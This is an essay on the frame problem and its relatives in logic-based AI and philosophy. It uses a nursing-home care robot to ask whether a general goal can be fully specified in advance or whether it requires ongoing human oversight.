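# The frame problem and whether a goal's application can be fully specified in advance

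## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The frame problem in artificial intelligence, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is how to state in logic what an action changes without also stating everything it leaves unchanged. Philosophers later used the name for the broader question of how any reasoner picks out what matters in a situation. Both problems bear on machines that pursue goals. A designer who gives a machine a general goal, such as keeping a patient comfortable, cannot list every circumstance that should change how the machine pursues it. This is the starting point of an argument for a stronger claim, that no finite specification can settle how a machine will apply such a goal and that designers can control how it does so only by continuing to oversee it.

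Suppose a care robot in a nursing home looks after one elderly resident. Its designer gives it the goal of keeping her comfortable, with three sensible exceptions. The robot must not exceed her prescribed dose of painkiller, even when she is in pain. It must take her through her physiotherapy exercises, although they hurt. And it must wake her if the fire alarm sounds. One night a friend across the corridor is dying, and she goes to sit with him. The chair is hard, the room is cold and her back aches. She would be more comfortable in bed by every measurement the robot can make, and none of the three exceptions applies. Almost anyone would bring her a blanket and leave her where she is. The designer would too, but didn't think of a vigil when writing the exceptions.

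"Keep her comfortable" is a general conceptual goal, meaning one stated with a broad concept that must be interpreted before it determines what to do. "Hold the room at 21 degrees" needs hardly any interpretation. The application of a goal is the step from the stated goal to what it requires in a particular situation, such as from "keep her comfortable" to "fetch a blanket". Control of interpretation is the designer's power to make the machine read the goal as the designer intends in every case, including unusual ones. Designers can pursue this control in two ways. Upfront specification is everything they fix before the machine acts: lists of exceptions, rules, defaults, examples, written principles, and the dispositions that training leaves in the machine. Adding a fourth exception at the factory is an example. Ongoing oversight consists of people, or systems acting for them, who watch the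 machine, answer its questions, and correct or stop it while it is in use, such as a night nurse whom the robot can page. The vigil is an unlisted case, which is a situation that matters to the goal but that the specification does not mention.

In a glossary of logical AI headed *A Lot of Concepts*, McCarthy calls broad concepts approximate concepts. One of his examples, the welfare of an animal, is close to comfort. An animal's welfare is fairly well defined over a few minutes, but what will benefit a newly hatched chick over the next year is not. McCarthy allows two views of such concepts. There may be a precise concept that people know incompletely, or the concept may itself be entirely approximate, like the edge of Mount Everest, which nobody has yet drawn and on which two geographers could agree only by conferring. The choice between these views matters for control. If comfort is precise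 but only partly known, the right reading of the vigil existed before that night, and the robot can match it or miss it. If comfort is entirely approximate, there may be no right reading until somebody decides on one.

### Four problems that share a name

Gryz (2013) observes in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* that the frame problem "clearly means different things to different people". The argument about goals rests on four separate difficulties.

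The frame problem in the narrow sense belongs to logic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, Murray Shanahan illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. Suppose someone paints an object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. Using classical logic, we can conclude that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because nothing in the rules prevents moving an object from changing its colour. The obvious fix is to add a statement for each property that each action leaves unchanged. With a hundred actions and a hundred properties, this takes nearly ten thousand statements, almost all of them trivial. Researchers instead wanted a single rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Shanahan considers the technical problem more or less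 solved, but Gryz doubts it because critics have found one proposed solution after another incomplete.

The qualification problem concerns the conditions under which an action works. We can easily write down that a passenger needs a ticket to board a plane, but the requirement that the passenger also be wearing clothes, in McCarthy's words, "needs to be kept inexplicit unless it somehow comes up". McCarthy also gave the example of a rowing boat, where anyone can always add another requirement. Thielscher's *Challenges for Action Theories* describes a driver who sets off without checking the tailpipe for a potato, although a potato there would stop the car from starting. People assume there are no such obstacles until evidence of one turns up. Richmond Thomason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), finds the same difficulty in just about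 any common-sense generalization, including those that aren't about actions. Philosophers know it as the problem of generalizations that hold only "other things being equal".

The ramification problem concerns an action's indirect effects. A description of flipping a switch might mention only the change in the switch's position. In Thielscher's example, flipping the switch also turns off a lamp, someone in the dark walks into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the set implodes and triggers the fire alarm. No one could put the whole chain into the description of "flip the switch". The ramification problem also interferes with the solution to the frame problem, because a program that treats everything unmentioned as unchanged will infer that the lamp is still on.

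Philosophers have mostly been interested in a wider problem, the relevance problem, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett made famous with a story about robots and a bomb. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard has to update its record of where the cup is, and of where the spoon is if a spoon was lying in the cup, but not of the room temperature. The problem is how the robot can find the facts worth checking without going through all of them. Which facts matter depends on what it is doing. If it is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is bare. A programmer could try to list which facts matter in which context, but the robot must then recognise the context, which again depends on picking out the relevant features. Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, saw a regress there. Thomason objects to calling this the frame problem,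 because so broad a reading covers the whole task of formalizing common sense and loses touch with the specific logical problems that AI researchers discovered. That is a fair objection to the label, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty.

The narrow frame problem bears on goals mostly by analogy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can penalise breaking the vase, but there may be too many other things the robot could damage, from electrical sockets to walls, to penalise them all. A footnote remarks that this seems, intuitively, related to the frame problem. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) explains that a designer has to specify what the machine should not do as well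 as what it should, just as a logician has to specify what an action does not change. It adds that patching the objective by hand misses every side effect that nobody foresaw or observed. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) calls this a version of the frame problem. But logicians can use "most things stay the same" as a default because it is a true generalization about the world, whereas "nothing else should change" is a demand, and often a mistaken one. The narrow problem also causes no difficulty for the care robot on the night of the vigil, because its model can correctly predict that wheeling the resident back to bed leaves her friend where he is.

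Ramifications matter more directly to goals, since much of the harm a machine does may be indirect. Krakovna and colleagues describe a machine that leaves a house to go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. One way to penalise side effects is to compare the result of each action with what would have happened if the machine had done nothing at that step. Once the door is open, the vase will break even if the machine does nothing, so the machine gets no further penalty for leaving the door open and has no incentive to go back and shut it.

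The vigil, though, is a qualification problem joined to a relevance problem. The robot follows something like the rule that a cold person with an aching back is more comfortable in bed, and the rule holds under conditions that nobody has written down. A driver with a potato in the tailpipe at least finds out, because the car does not start. When the robot puts the resident to bed, every step succeeds, her skin temperature rises, and no instrument shows that the rule has failed. Her friend's condition, which would have made the difference, may even be in the nursing home's records, but the robot would have to treat it as relevant to the resident's comfort.

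### The argument in five steps

With these ideas in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The situations that a general conceptual goal may meet are open-ended.
2. Any specification is finite.
3. So some exceptions that matter to the goal are unlisted.
4. In an unlisted case, the designer's reading prevails only if someone rules on the case at the time.
5. So control of interpretation requires ongoing oversight.

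Formal logic, philosophical argument and contract theory (the economics of agreements that cannot cover every possible event) mainly test steps 1 to 3. Theorems about machine objectives, experiments with people and language models, and records of systems in use mainly test steps 4 and 5.

Step 1 is true only in some settings. McCarthy contrasts a bounded situation, in which a person has decided beforehand which phenomena to take into account, with the common-sense situation, in which there is no prior limit on the facts that may be relevant. His example of a bounded system is Mycin, an early medical program whose world contained diseases, symptoms and drugs, but no doctors or events in time, and only one implicit patient. Step 1 is false for a machine confined to such a world, so the argument doesn't apply to it. A care robot works in an open world, where the possible objects, events and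 distinctions are not settled in advance. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) gives a further reason for step 1, which is that powerful systems change the world their specification was written for, so even a list that was complete on the first day would go out of date. Spizzirri grants that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool under outside monitoring.

### Finite length and finite coverage

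Step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2, because a finite text can cover infinitely many cases. The phrase "all even numbers" does so in three words. If the designer of the care robot had written "never move her against her wishes", that rule would have covered the vigil and every other unforeseen night when she did not want to be moved. To reach step 3, the argument also needs the premise that the exceptions to a goal like comfort follow no pattern that anyone could state.

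A run of failed repairs makes that premise plausible, but it is weak evidence that no repair could succeed, particularly when only three were tried. The rule about the resident's wishes fails when she is confused with fever and refuses to leave a bath that has gone cold. The designer can add "unless she is confused", but then has to deal with confused people whose wishes should still count. Each repair is short and general, and each seems to have exceptions of its own.

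A designer can also cover every case with a general exception. "Keep her comfortable unless there is good reason not to" is finite and leaves out no exception. Amodei and colleagues think that designers who write "perform task X" should have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". A clause like that applies to the vigil but doesn't determine what the machine should do during it. That depends on how the machine interprets "good reason" or "common sense", so the designer has no more control than before.

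Moral philosophers have also debated the missing premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes a position, principled particularism, that is almost exactly step 3: some principle explains each moral truth, but no finite set of principles explains them all. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith oppose a stronger view, that the actions falling under a moral concept have no natural feature in common. They point out that people learn a concept such as "game" or "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it correctly to new ones, which would be hard to explain if the instances shared no pattern, however complicated. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, answers that hardly anyone has produced such a pattern even for "game", and that the three still need to explain how people grasp a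 pattern they cannot put into words. The dispute is unresolved, but it separates two claims that the argument about machines tends to merge. One is that there is no pattern, and the other is that there is a pattern that a learner can pick up but nobody can write down. If the second is true, step 3 holds for written rules, but a trained disposition, which is also part of the upfront specification, might still cover the vigil.

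### Why step 4 is a separate claim

Step 3, if true, implies only that the specification will run out, not what the machine will do when that happens. A human nurse given the same instruction and the same three exceptions would also find the vigil missing from the list, and would fetch the blanket without telephoning anybody. In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009), Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons conclude from the frame problem that exceptionless general principles probably do not capture all of morality, and that human beings can master morality without them. If they are right, step 3 is true of people but step 4 is false of them. Whether a machine can do what the nurse does depends on the machine, and designers have ways of trying to settle how it interprets an instruction without giving it a list of exceptions.

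A defender of step 4 will reply that the nurse's good sense is not control by the employer, who was lucky or hired well. "Control" is ambiguous here. If it means a guarantee that holds in every possible case, agreement that merely happens to occur does not count. Step 4 is then hard to deny, but it implies little about how often a robot would go wrong without a supervisor. If control means that the machine reliably interprets the goal as its designer would, step 4 is an empirical claim and may be false. The case for step 4 is strongest where the concept is entirely approximate. McCarthy mentions the offence of conspiring to assault a federal official, and asks whether it covers criminals who wrongly believe that their victim is a federal official. Where the statute's wording leaves that open, a court has to decide, and there would be no settled answer for a machine that applied the statute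 before the court ruled.

Step 5 makes oversight necessary for control, but not sufficient. The night nurse can rule on the vigil only if someone or something first notices that there is a question. A robot that pages her whenever it is uncertain will not page her here, because by its own measurements this is a clear case of a cold woman in a hard chair. People's attention is also limited. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and note that it may have to ask people only fairly infrequently whether they have lost anything. Spizzirri likewise says that referring every decision to human judgment does not scale. He attributes the problem to specifications that have stopped changing in response to what they govern, and looks for a remedy in machines whose values keep developing through interaction. One can therefore accept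 the first three steps and conclude that the specification must stay open to revision, without agreeing that a supervisor has to be on duty when the vigil begins.

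## Logic: finite rules with an open-ended set of exceptions

Step 3 of the argument assumes that a finite rule must go wrong wherever its author forgot an exception. Researchers in logic-based AI met this difficulty when writing simpler rules than goals, about what happens when a robot paints, moves or starts something. Over about thirty years, they worked out how to write a short rule that leaves its exceptions open. Their methods, and where those methods failed, show how much of the argument depends on the specification being finite.

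### Frame axioms

The example of the painted object lacked a premise that moving a thing leaves its colour alone. McCarthy and Hayes called premises of this kind "frame axioms". If Paint(x, c) stands for painting object x in colour c, and Move(x, p) for moving it to position p, the example needs two:

- If x has colour c, it still has colour c after Move(x, p).
- If x is in position p, it is still there after Paint(x, c).

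With M actions and N properties, the designer needs almost M × N frame axioms. Suppose a robot has 100 actions and its designer describes the world with 500 properties. That makes 50,000 action-property pairs. If each action changes two properties, 200 pairs need an effect rule and the other 49,800 need a frame axiom. Brachman and Levesque (2005) estimate the general count at about twice actions times properties, since a property that is false must also stay false, which would give roughly 100,000 here. They give the example of an object's colour, which stays the same when somebody picks something up, opens a door, uses the phone or elects a new Prime Minister of Canada.

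The list is tedious but finite, and a program could generate most of it. A worse problem is that the axioms are not quite true. As Shanahan points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moving an object does change its colour if it lands in a pot of paint. The designer may not have thought of that when writing the axiom for Move, and should still be able to rely on the axiom when there is no paint nearby.

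### Monotonicity

Classical logic cannot express a rule of this kind because it is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. In symbols, if A ⊢ q and A ⊆ B, then B ⊢ q, where A and B are sets of premises and A ⊢ q means that q can be proved from A. As McCarthy explains in *Circumscription*, any proof of q from A is also a proof from B, because B contains every premise the proof uses.

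Suppose somebody moves a red chair into a pot of blue paint. If the designer wrote "moving a thing never changes its colour", we can prove that the chair is still red. When we add the observation that it is blue, the first proof is still valid, so the premises contradict each other, and classical logic lets us derive anything from a contradiction. The designer could avoid this by writing "moving a thing does not change its colour unless it lands in paint", but then we would have to prove that a chair did not land in paint before concluding that it is still red. Every further exception adds another fact to prove before we can use the rule, so a rule with enough exceptions to be true is nearly useless.

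### The boat and the potato

McCarthy met the same problem in stating when an action will succeed. To cross a river in a rowing boat, one needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. A rule that listed many such conditions would be too cumbersome to use, and McCarthy (1979) wrote in a draft, *Circumscription and philosophy*, that somebody could always come up with "additional requirements not yet stated". The draft describes the conditions as "an infinite amount of detail", while the later *Circumscription* refers to an "impractical and implausible number of qualifications". The later wording is safer because McCarthy offers no proof that there are infinitely many conditions, and it is enough to make the practical point.

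*Circumscription* also gives a humorous example based on a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone proposes walking half a mile upstream and using the bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, this person replies that it doesn't rule one out either. If we exclude bridges, the person proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When we give up and explain the standard solution, the person objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy thinks it would be cheating to add a sentence saying that there is no other way across and nothing can go wrong with the boat, because people solve the puzzle without one.

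The potato in the tailpipe, an example that others credit to McCarthy, shows why checking for exceptions does not solve the problem. If "there is no potato in the tailpipe" were an ordinary precondition for starting a car, a robot would have to inspect the tailpipe before every journey. Even then, as Thielscher notes in *The Qualification Problem*, somebody could block the pipe while the driver walks to the front door and sits down.

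### Circumscription

McCarthy's solution was to let the reasoner assume that nothing is wrong. The rule for the boat becomes "a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it". On its own this rule is empty, because it means only that the boat works unless it doesn't. It becomes useful when combined with circumscription, a principle by which the reasoner assumes that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has.

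McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, builds this around a single predicate, Ab, for "abnormal". A model is a complete way the world could be that fits the premises. Circumscription prefers the models in which as little as possible is abnormal, and it licenses only the conclusions that are true in all of them. Written as a formula, it is roughly

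A(Ab, Q) ∧ ¬∃P, R [A(P, R) ∧ P ⊂ Ab].

Here A stands for the premises and Q for the other predicates whose extent may vary. The formula means that the premises hold, and that removing one or more things from the set of abnormal things would violate them, however Q varies.

A simplified form of one of Thielscher's examples shows how it works. A robot stacks toy blocks on a table, and its designer supplies three premises:

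1. Clear(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → CanMove(x). The robot can move a block with nothing on top of it, unless the block is abnormal.
2. Glued(x) → Ab(x). A block that is glued to the table is abnormal.
3. Clear(A). Block A has nothing on top of it.

These premises don't require any block to be abnormal, so in the preferred models Ab applies to nothing. ¬Ab(A) therefore holds, and premise 1 gives CanMove(A). If we add the fact Glued(A), premise 2 makes block A abnormal in every model, so premise 1 no longer applies to it and we can no longer infer CanMove(A). Adding a premise has removed a conclusion, which is impossible in classical logic. The designer did not have to edit the rule about moving blocks, and no contradiction arose.

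New exceptions are easy to add. In McCarthy's axioms about birds, birds fly unless they are abnormal, and ostriches and penguins are abnormal. Adding another kind of flightless bird takes two more axioms and doesn't change the existing ones. Since everything is abnormal in some way, McCarthy attaches each abnormality to an aspect of a thing, so a penguin can be an exception to the rule about flying and still have feathers. McCarthy contrasts circumscription with probability theory, which normally requires defining all the possibilities first. With circumscription, we conjecture that the cases we know of are the only ones, and when another turns up, we can keep the axioms we have.

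The designer must still decide which predicates the minimisation may vary, and a careless choice gives odd results. In the bird example, "flies" has to vary, or the axioms would determine nothing about flight. But if "bird", "ostrich", "penguin" and "canary" may vary as well, circumscription implies that there are no birds, because having none is the easiest way to avoid abnormal ones.

### The Yale shooting problem

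McCarthy hoped that minimising abnormality would also solve the frame problem. One rule would replace the thousands of frame axioms: a fact true before an event is still true afterwards, unless it is abnormal with respect to that event. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this rule on a very small story. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person whom later writers call Fred. The premises are that Fred is alive at the start, that loading a gun makes it loaded, that a shot from a loaded gun kills Fred (so his being alive is abnormal with respect to that shot), and that all other facts persist unless abnormal.

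Everybody expects Fred to die. But the premises allow two stories in which abnormality is minimal:

| | Expected story | Unintended story |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| The one abnormality | Fred's being alive ends with the shot | The gun's being loaded ends during the wait |

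Each story contains exactly one abnormality. In one, the gun is still loaded when it is fired, and the abnormality is Fred's death. In the other, the abnormality is that the gun became unloaded for no reason during the wait. Neither story's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so circumscription cannot select the expected story. We can infer only that Fred ends up either alive or dead.

Hanks and McDermott found the same result when they wrote the story in two rival systems of default reasoning, one by the logician Raymond Reiter and one by McDermott. Fred dies if we assume normality wherever possible while working forwards from the beginning, but he survives if we work backwards from the end. One repair is to prefer stories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, but this preference is also only sometimes right. Hanks and McDermott remark that if several years passed between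 the loading and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. They conclude that "the real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion", by which they mean that the knowledge lies in the choice of which abnormalities to prefer, and that the logical axiom only records a choice somebody has made on other grounds.

This example is discouraging for a designer. Experts wrote the text, it was short, and every human reader would have understood what they intended, yet its formal consequences were different. Fixing it did not require oversight, however, because researchers found the fault by working through the axioms and corrected it there. Lifschitz adds in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that the damage to default reasoning was smaller than people thought at the time. Under the rule Reiter himself proposed in 1980, if something has a property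 before an action, and it is consistent to assume that it keeps the property, one concludes that it does. Hanks and McDermott had not tested that rule, but had put McCarthy's abnormality predicate into Reiter's system. Once programs could reason with Reiter's rule, it worked well enough for a serious application, a program that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts of its thruster system had failed.

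Handling time more carefully does not settle every conflict between defaults. Reiter's example was Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not. Circumscription avoids a contradiction, but yields only that Nixon is abnormal either as a Quaker or as a Republican. The vigil has the same form if the care robot's designer wrote two defaults, that a cold resident is better off in bed and that a resident is better off where she has chosen to sit. Both apply, and unless the designer has ranked them, the robot can draw neither conclusion.

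### Successor-state axioms

Reiter later took another route that uses no defaults. Instead of stating what each action leaves unchanged, the designer states, for each property, everything that can change it. Lifschitz illustrates the idea with a room. Alice is in it, Bob is not, and Bob enters. The designer adds two statements to the rule that anyone who enters will be inside: a person who was outside and is now inside must have entered, and nobody who was inside is now outside. Together these are equivalent to

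In-after(x) ↔ Enter(x) ∨ In-before(x),

from which it follows that both Alice and Bob are in the room. Reiter's successor-state axioms have this form. For the colour of an object, the axiom is

Colour(x, c, result(a, s)) ↔ a = Paint(x, c) ∨ [Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d (d ≠ c ∧ a = Paint(x, d))],

where result(a, s) is the situation that follows when somebody performs action a in situation s. In words, x has colour c after the action if and only if the action was painting x that colour, or x already had that colour and the action was not painting it a different one. Moving a blue chair to the garden is not painting it, so the chair is still blue. The designer needs one such axiom for each property. For the robot with 100 actions and 500 properties, that makes 500 axioms in place of nearly 50,000.

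The axiom is economical because the words "if and only if" mean that its list of causes is complete. The pot of paint is a cause missing from that list, so it makes the axiom false. Because the logic is classical, the designer can't simply add the pot of paint as a further fact and has to replace the axiom. Reiter called the method "a simple solution (sometimes)" in his paper's title. It suits worlds whose causes are all known and easy to attach to actions. The Space Shuttle program was a harder case because flipping a switch had indirect effects that depended on many other rules about the equipment, and its programmers used the default instead.

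Successor-state axioms solve the representational frame problem but not the inferential one, a distinction Thielscher (1999) draws in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*. A program that reasons with these axioms must carry every fact forward separately through every action. With 500 properties and ten actions, that would mean 5,000 inferences, even if the robot had only moved a chair. Thielscher's alternative, the fluent calculus, treats the state of the world as a collection of facts. An action removes some facts and adds others, and the rest need no inference.

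### Obstacles with causes

Thielscher's *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (1996) gives an example with the same difficulty as the Yale shooting problem. Somebody tries to put a potato in a tailpipe and then tries to start the engine. We expect the potato to go in and the engine not to start. Minimising abnormality also allows a second outcome, in which an unexplained obstacle, perhaps the potato's surprising weight, keeps it out and the engine starts normally. Each outcome involves one abnormality, so minimisation doesn't rule out either. In a similar example about gluing blocks to a table, no action was possible in every minimal model, so the robot could plan nothing.

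Thielscher's remedy treats an abnormality as a property, like colour or position, that actions can cause. The reasoner assumes that there are no abnormalities at the start and that none arise later unless something causes them. A potato in the tailpipe causes a blockage, which is enough to explain why the engine fails to start. Nothing in the story would cause the potato to be too heavy, so the reasoner rules out that alternative and keeps only the expected story.

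The later version of the theory also covers what a robot should infer when an action fails. If the robot drops a block it is carrying, it first assumes an accident and tries again. After a second failure, it concludes that something is wrong with the block, such as a slippery surface. The designer can also rank explanations, for instance by making a faulty gripper more likely than an immovable block. The theory allows for obstacles that nobody has listed. Thielscher calls a failure "miraculous" if no cause known to the reasoner can explain it, and the theory uses this explanation only as a last resort. A program based on this work has controlled robots. *A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification Problem* (Kartha, 2001) reached a related result, combining solutions to the qualification and frame problems by using nested abnormality theories, a development of circumscription.

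Recovery of this kind begins when the robot notices a failure, and on the night of the vigil it would notice none.

Shanahan's verdict that the narrow frame problem is "more-or-less solved" is fair as a claim about representing actions and their effects. Several formalisms now let a designer describe actions concisely and draw the right conclusions, even when actions happen at the same time, have uncertain results or produce indirect effects. The verdict does not extend to the computational side of the qualification problem, which Thielscher leaves open. The designer no longer has to put every obstacle into the rule for an action. But before a standard theorem prover can assume that an action is normal, it has to check that the assumption is consistent with everything else, which involves considering and excluding each potential obstacle that the axioms describe.

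### Defaults and general goals

In its crude form, the argument about goals holds that a finite rule is wrong wherever its author has missed an exception. Default reasoning refutes that. The care robot's designer can write

Cold(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → BetterInBed(x),

and anybody can later add

Vigil(x) → Ab(x).

The rule about cold residents is finite, but its exceptions are open-ended. A new exception corrects the conclusion without changing the rule. Step 3 is right that the text still omits some exceptions, but leaving them out does not make the text false.

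However, a default does not make the text any more helpful on the night. Before anyone has told the robot about vigils, its premises contain no reason to call the resident abnormal, so it infers that she is better off in bed, just as it would from a rule with no exceptions. A default is better only once the robot has been told of an exception. McCarthy writes that the correctness of a circumscribed conclusion depends on our having "taken into account" all relevant facts. We can rely on that in a puzzle, because by convention nothing exists beyond what the text mentions or implies. But if six people really came to a riverbank and asked for help in crossing, McCarthy observes, we would treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis.

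An exception must also be expressible in the language the designer used to write the rules. Thielscher's basic model of the car has just four properties: whether there is a potato in the tailpipe, whether the pipe is clogged, whether the engine is running and whether the potato is too heavy. The model cannot represent a flat battery, so the robot could record the failure to start as a miracle, but not the reason for it. Somebody would first have to add a term for the battery's condition, and Jerry Fodor has doubted that there is any principled way to decide which properties belong in such a vocabulary. Language models are not confined to a programmer's list of predicates, though they too make mistakes on problems of this kind.

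McCarthy described a drawback of circumscription that solves part of this difficulty. To use circumscription on the boat, our language must include an odd sort of entity, "something wrong with the boat", which might be a leak, a missing oar or something we have no name for. A nurse supervising the robot could use such a placeholder to enter that the resident is abnormal tonight, and the robot would stop inferring that the resident belongs in bed, even if it had no word for a vigil. But the entry would cover only that night, and without a word for what made the night different, the robot could not recognise the next vigil.

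Even with the right vocabulary, a fact doesn't count as an exception unless a rule connects it to the abnormality predicate. In the blocks example, if we delete premise 2 and then add that block A is glued down, we can still infer that the robot can move it, because no remaining premise makes being glued down an exception. The care robot would have the same problem if the nursing home's records mentioned the dying friend but no rule linked that to the resident's comfort.

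McCarthy's survey of the uses of default reasoning suggests two possible sources of the missing link. One is the person who gives the instruction. If a customer orders a birdcage and the builder leaves off the top, the customer can refuse to pay even without having said that the bird could fly. If the bird is a penguin, the customer should have said so, and cannot complain about paying for a needless top. This convention works because the customer knows about the penguin when placing the order. The care robot's designer wrote the comfort goal long before the friend fell ill, and so had no such fact to mention.

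Another use is to express a policy, for example that a meeting will be on Wednesday unless somebody explicitly decides otherwise. This kind of rule has no hidden exceptions, because only a decision counts as one. The designer could likewise tell the robot to help a cold resident to bed unless a member of staff has decided otherwise. That specification is complete and covers the vigil, but it gives the right result only if a member of staff knows about the vigil and makes the decision in time.

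But the link does not logically have to come from a supervisor. A designer who had never imagined this night might still have written a rule that suspends the ordinary rules about comfort when someone close to a resident dies or becomes seriously ill. With that rule and the nursing home's records, the robot would have left her in the chair while the nurse was busy elsewhere. A formalism cannot determine whether designers can write enough rules that broad, or train a machine to behave as though they had.

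## Philosophical argument: relevance and the limits of principles

The care robot could be given a rule that suspends the usual rules about comfort when a resident's friend is dying. The rule will help only if the robot connects it, that night, with an entry in the nursing home's records about the man across the corridor. The records also hold thousands of other entries, such as menus and laundry lists. Philosophers who took up the frame problem around 1980 asked how any reasoner, human or mechanical, makes such a connection without going through everything it knows. Some later writers also drew conclusions about ethics, and those conclusions bear more directly on goals.

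### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) opens with a story about a robot, R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the key and pulls the wagon out before the bomb goes off, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had that fact in its memory but had not worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb out along with the battery.

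Its designers build another robot, R1D1, that deduces the side effects of a plan before carrying it out. Faced with the same wagon, R1D1 proves that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes just after it starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. The designers then build R2D1, which sorts implications by relevance so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits motionless outside the room. When the designers shout at it to do something, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, each of which it has to put on a list, and then the bomb goes off.

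R1's failure is the ramification problem. Dennett traces it to a shortcut in early planning programs, which assumed that an action changes only what its definition mentions. R1D1 reasons correctly and would have got to the bomb eventually, but nothing in its method makes it consider the bomb before the walls. R2D1 has a sound test of relevance but fails because it applies the test to one implication after another, and examining each implication takes time even when the robot dismisses it. To save its battery, a robot must leave most of what it knows unexamined, and the part it leaves must be irrelevant to the task.

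More knowledge would not help. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions. It knows that the bomb has a 0.997 probability of staying on the wagon, and that there is a 0.999996 probability of there being no live elephants in the room. It still has to find the probability that matters among all the others. Dennett denies that the frame problem is just the old problem of induction, which asks what we should believe about the future given our evidence, because a robot could believe exactly what it should and still be unable to use those beliefs in time.

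One response, from the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, was to store stereotypes of common situations, called frames and scripts, which a program could use to determine what to attend to and what to take for granted. Dennett describes this as an attempt to solve in advance the frame problems a machine is likely to meet, which makes it a form of upfront specification. Such programs did well when events followed the stereotype or an expected variation on it. Otherwise, they behaved like insects stuck in fixed routines, and a designer had to add a provision for the case that had gone wrong, much like the growing list of exceptions to the comfort goal. But Dennett looks for a machine that learns from its errors without a designer's intervention, which is different from having a supervisor on duty.

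### Fodor and the fridgeons

Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that no limit can be set in advance on which of our beliefs may bear on which others. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, illustrates this with a football match whose result bears on whether there is beer in a friend's fridge, because the friend supports one of the teams and drinks too much whenever it wins. Whether a fact is relevant therefore depends on what else is true, so the designer of the care robot could not have tagged each entry in the nursing home's records in advance as relevant or irrelevant to comfort. An entry about another patient's breathing, for example, matters tonight only because of a friendship.

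Fodor drew a much broader conclusion from this. A computer program operates on the local form of each symbol, but a belief's relevance depends on how it relates to a whole body of beliefs, so Fodor doubted that general human reasoning is computation at all. Step 1 of the argument about goals requires only the weaker claim that nobody can list beforehand the kinds of fact that may turn out to matter. The football example makes that claim plausible for any machine that works among people.

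Fodor's other example is about the vocabulary we use to describe change. *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (Sperber and Wilson, 1996) quotes his definition: x is a fridgeon at time t if and only if x is a particle at t and Fodor's fridge is on at t. Whenever Fodor switches on the fridge, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon. The default assumption that most things stay the same when somebody acts is therefore true only if we don't count properties like this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that logicians can represent the effect on fridgeons easily and concisely. Stating a principle that excludes fridgeons from the vocabulary is harder. A designer who tells a robot to change as little as possible relies on such a principle without stating it, since the robot should never touch a refrigerator if fridgeons count.

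Sperber and Wilson reply that people ignore fridgeons because nothing further follows from being one. Refrigerated food, by contrast, keeps longer and tastes different, and those facts have further consequences. Concepts are useful because they support inferences like these, and they usually do so by embodying a causal theory. Sperber and Wilson concede that a concept can support many inferences and still be worthless, as in astrology, so their test does not replace the missing principle. But it gives some reason to think that a machine that had learned a lot about people would have a concept of sitting with the dying, because so much follows from it about what a person wants and will later regret.

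### A regress of contexts

Even with the right concepts, a machine must recognise which situation it is in. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, argues that a program cannot do this by rules, because at every level it needs a wider context to determine which features are relevant. To identify two dots in a picture as eyes, the program must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must have picked out the shape and the hair from among shadows and highlights, and these stand out as relevant only in a wider context, such as a domestic scene where one expects faces. It must also have recognised the scene as social rather than, for example, meteorological, or it might have selected the clouds instead of the people.

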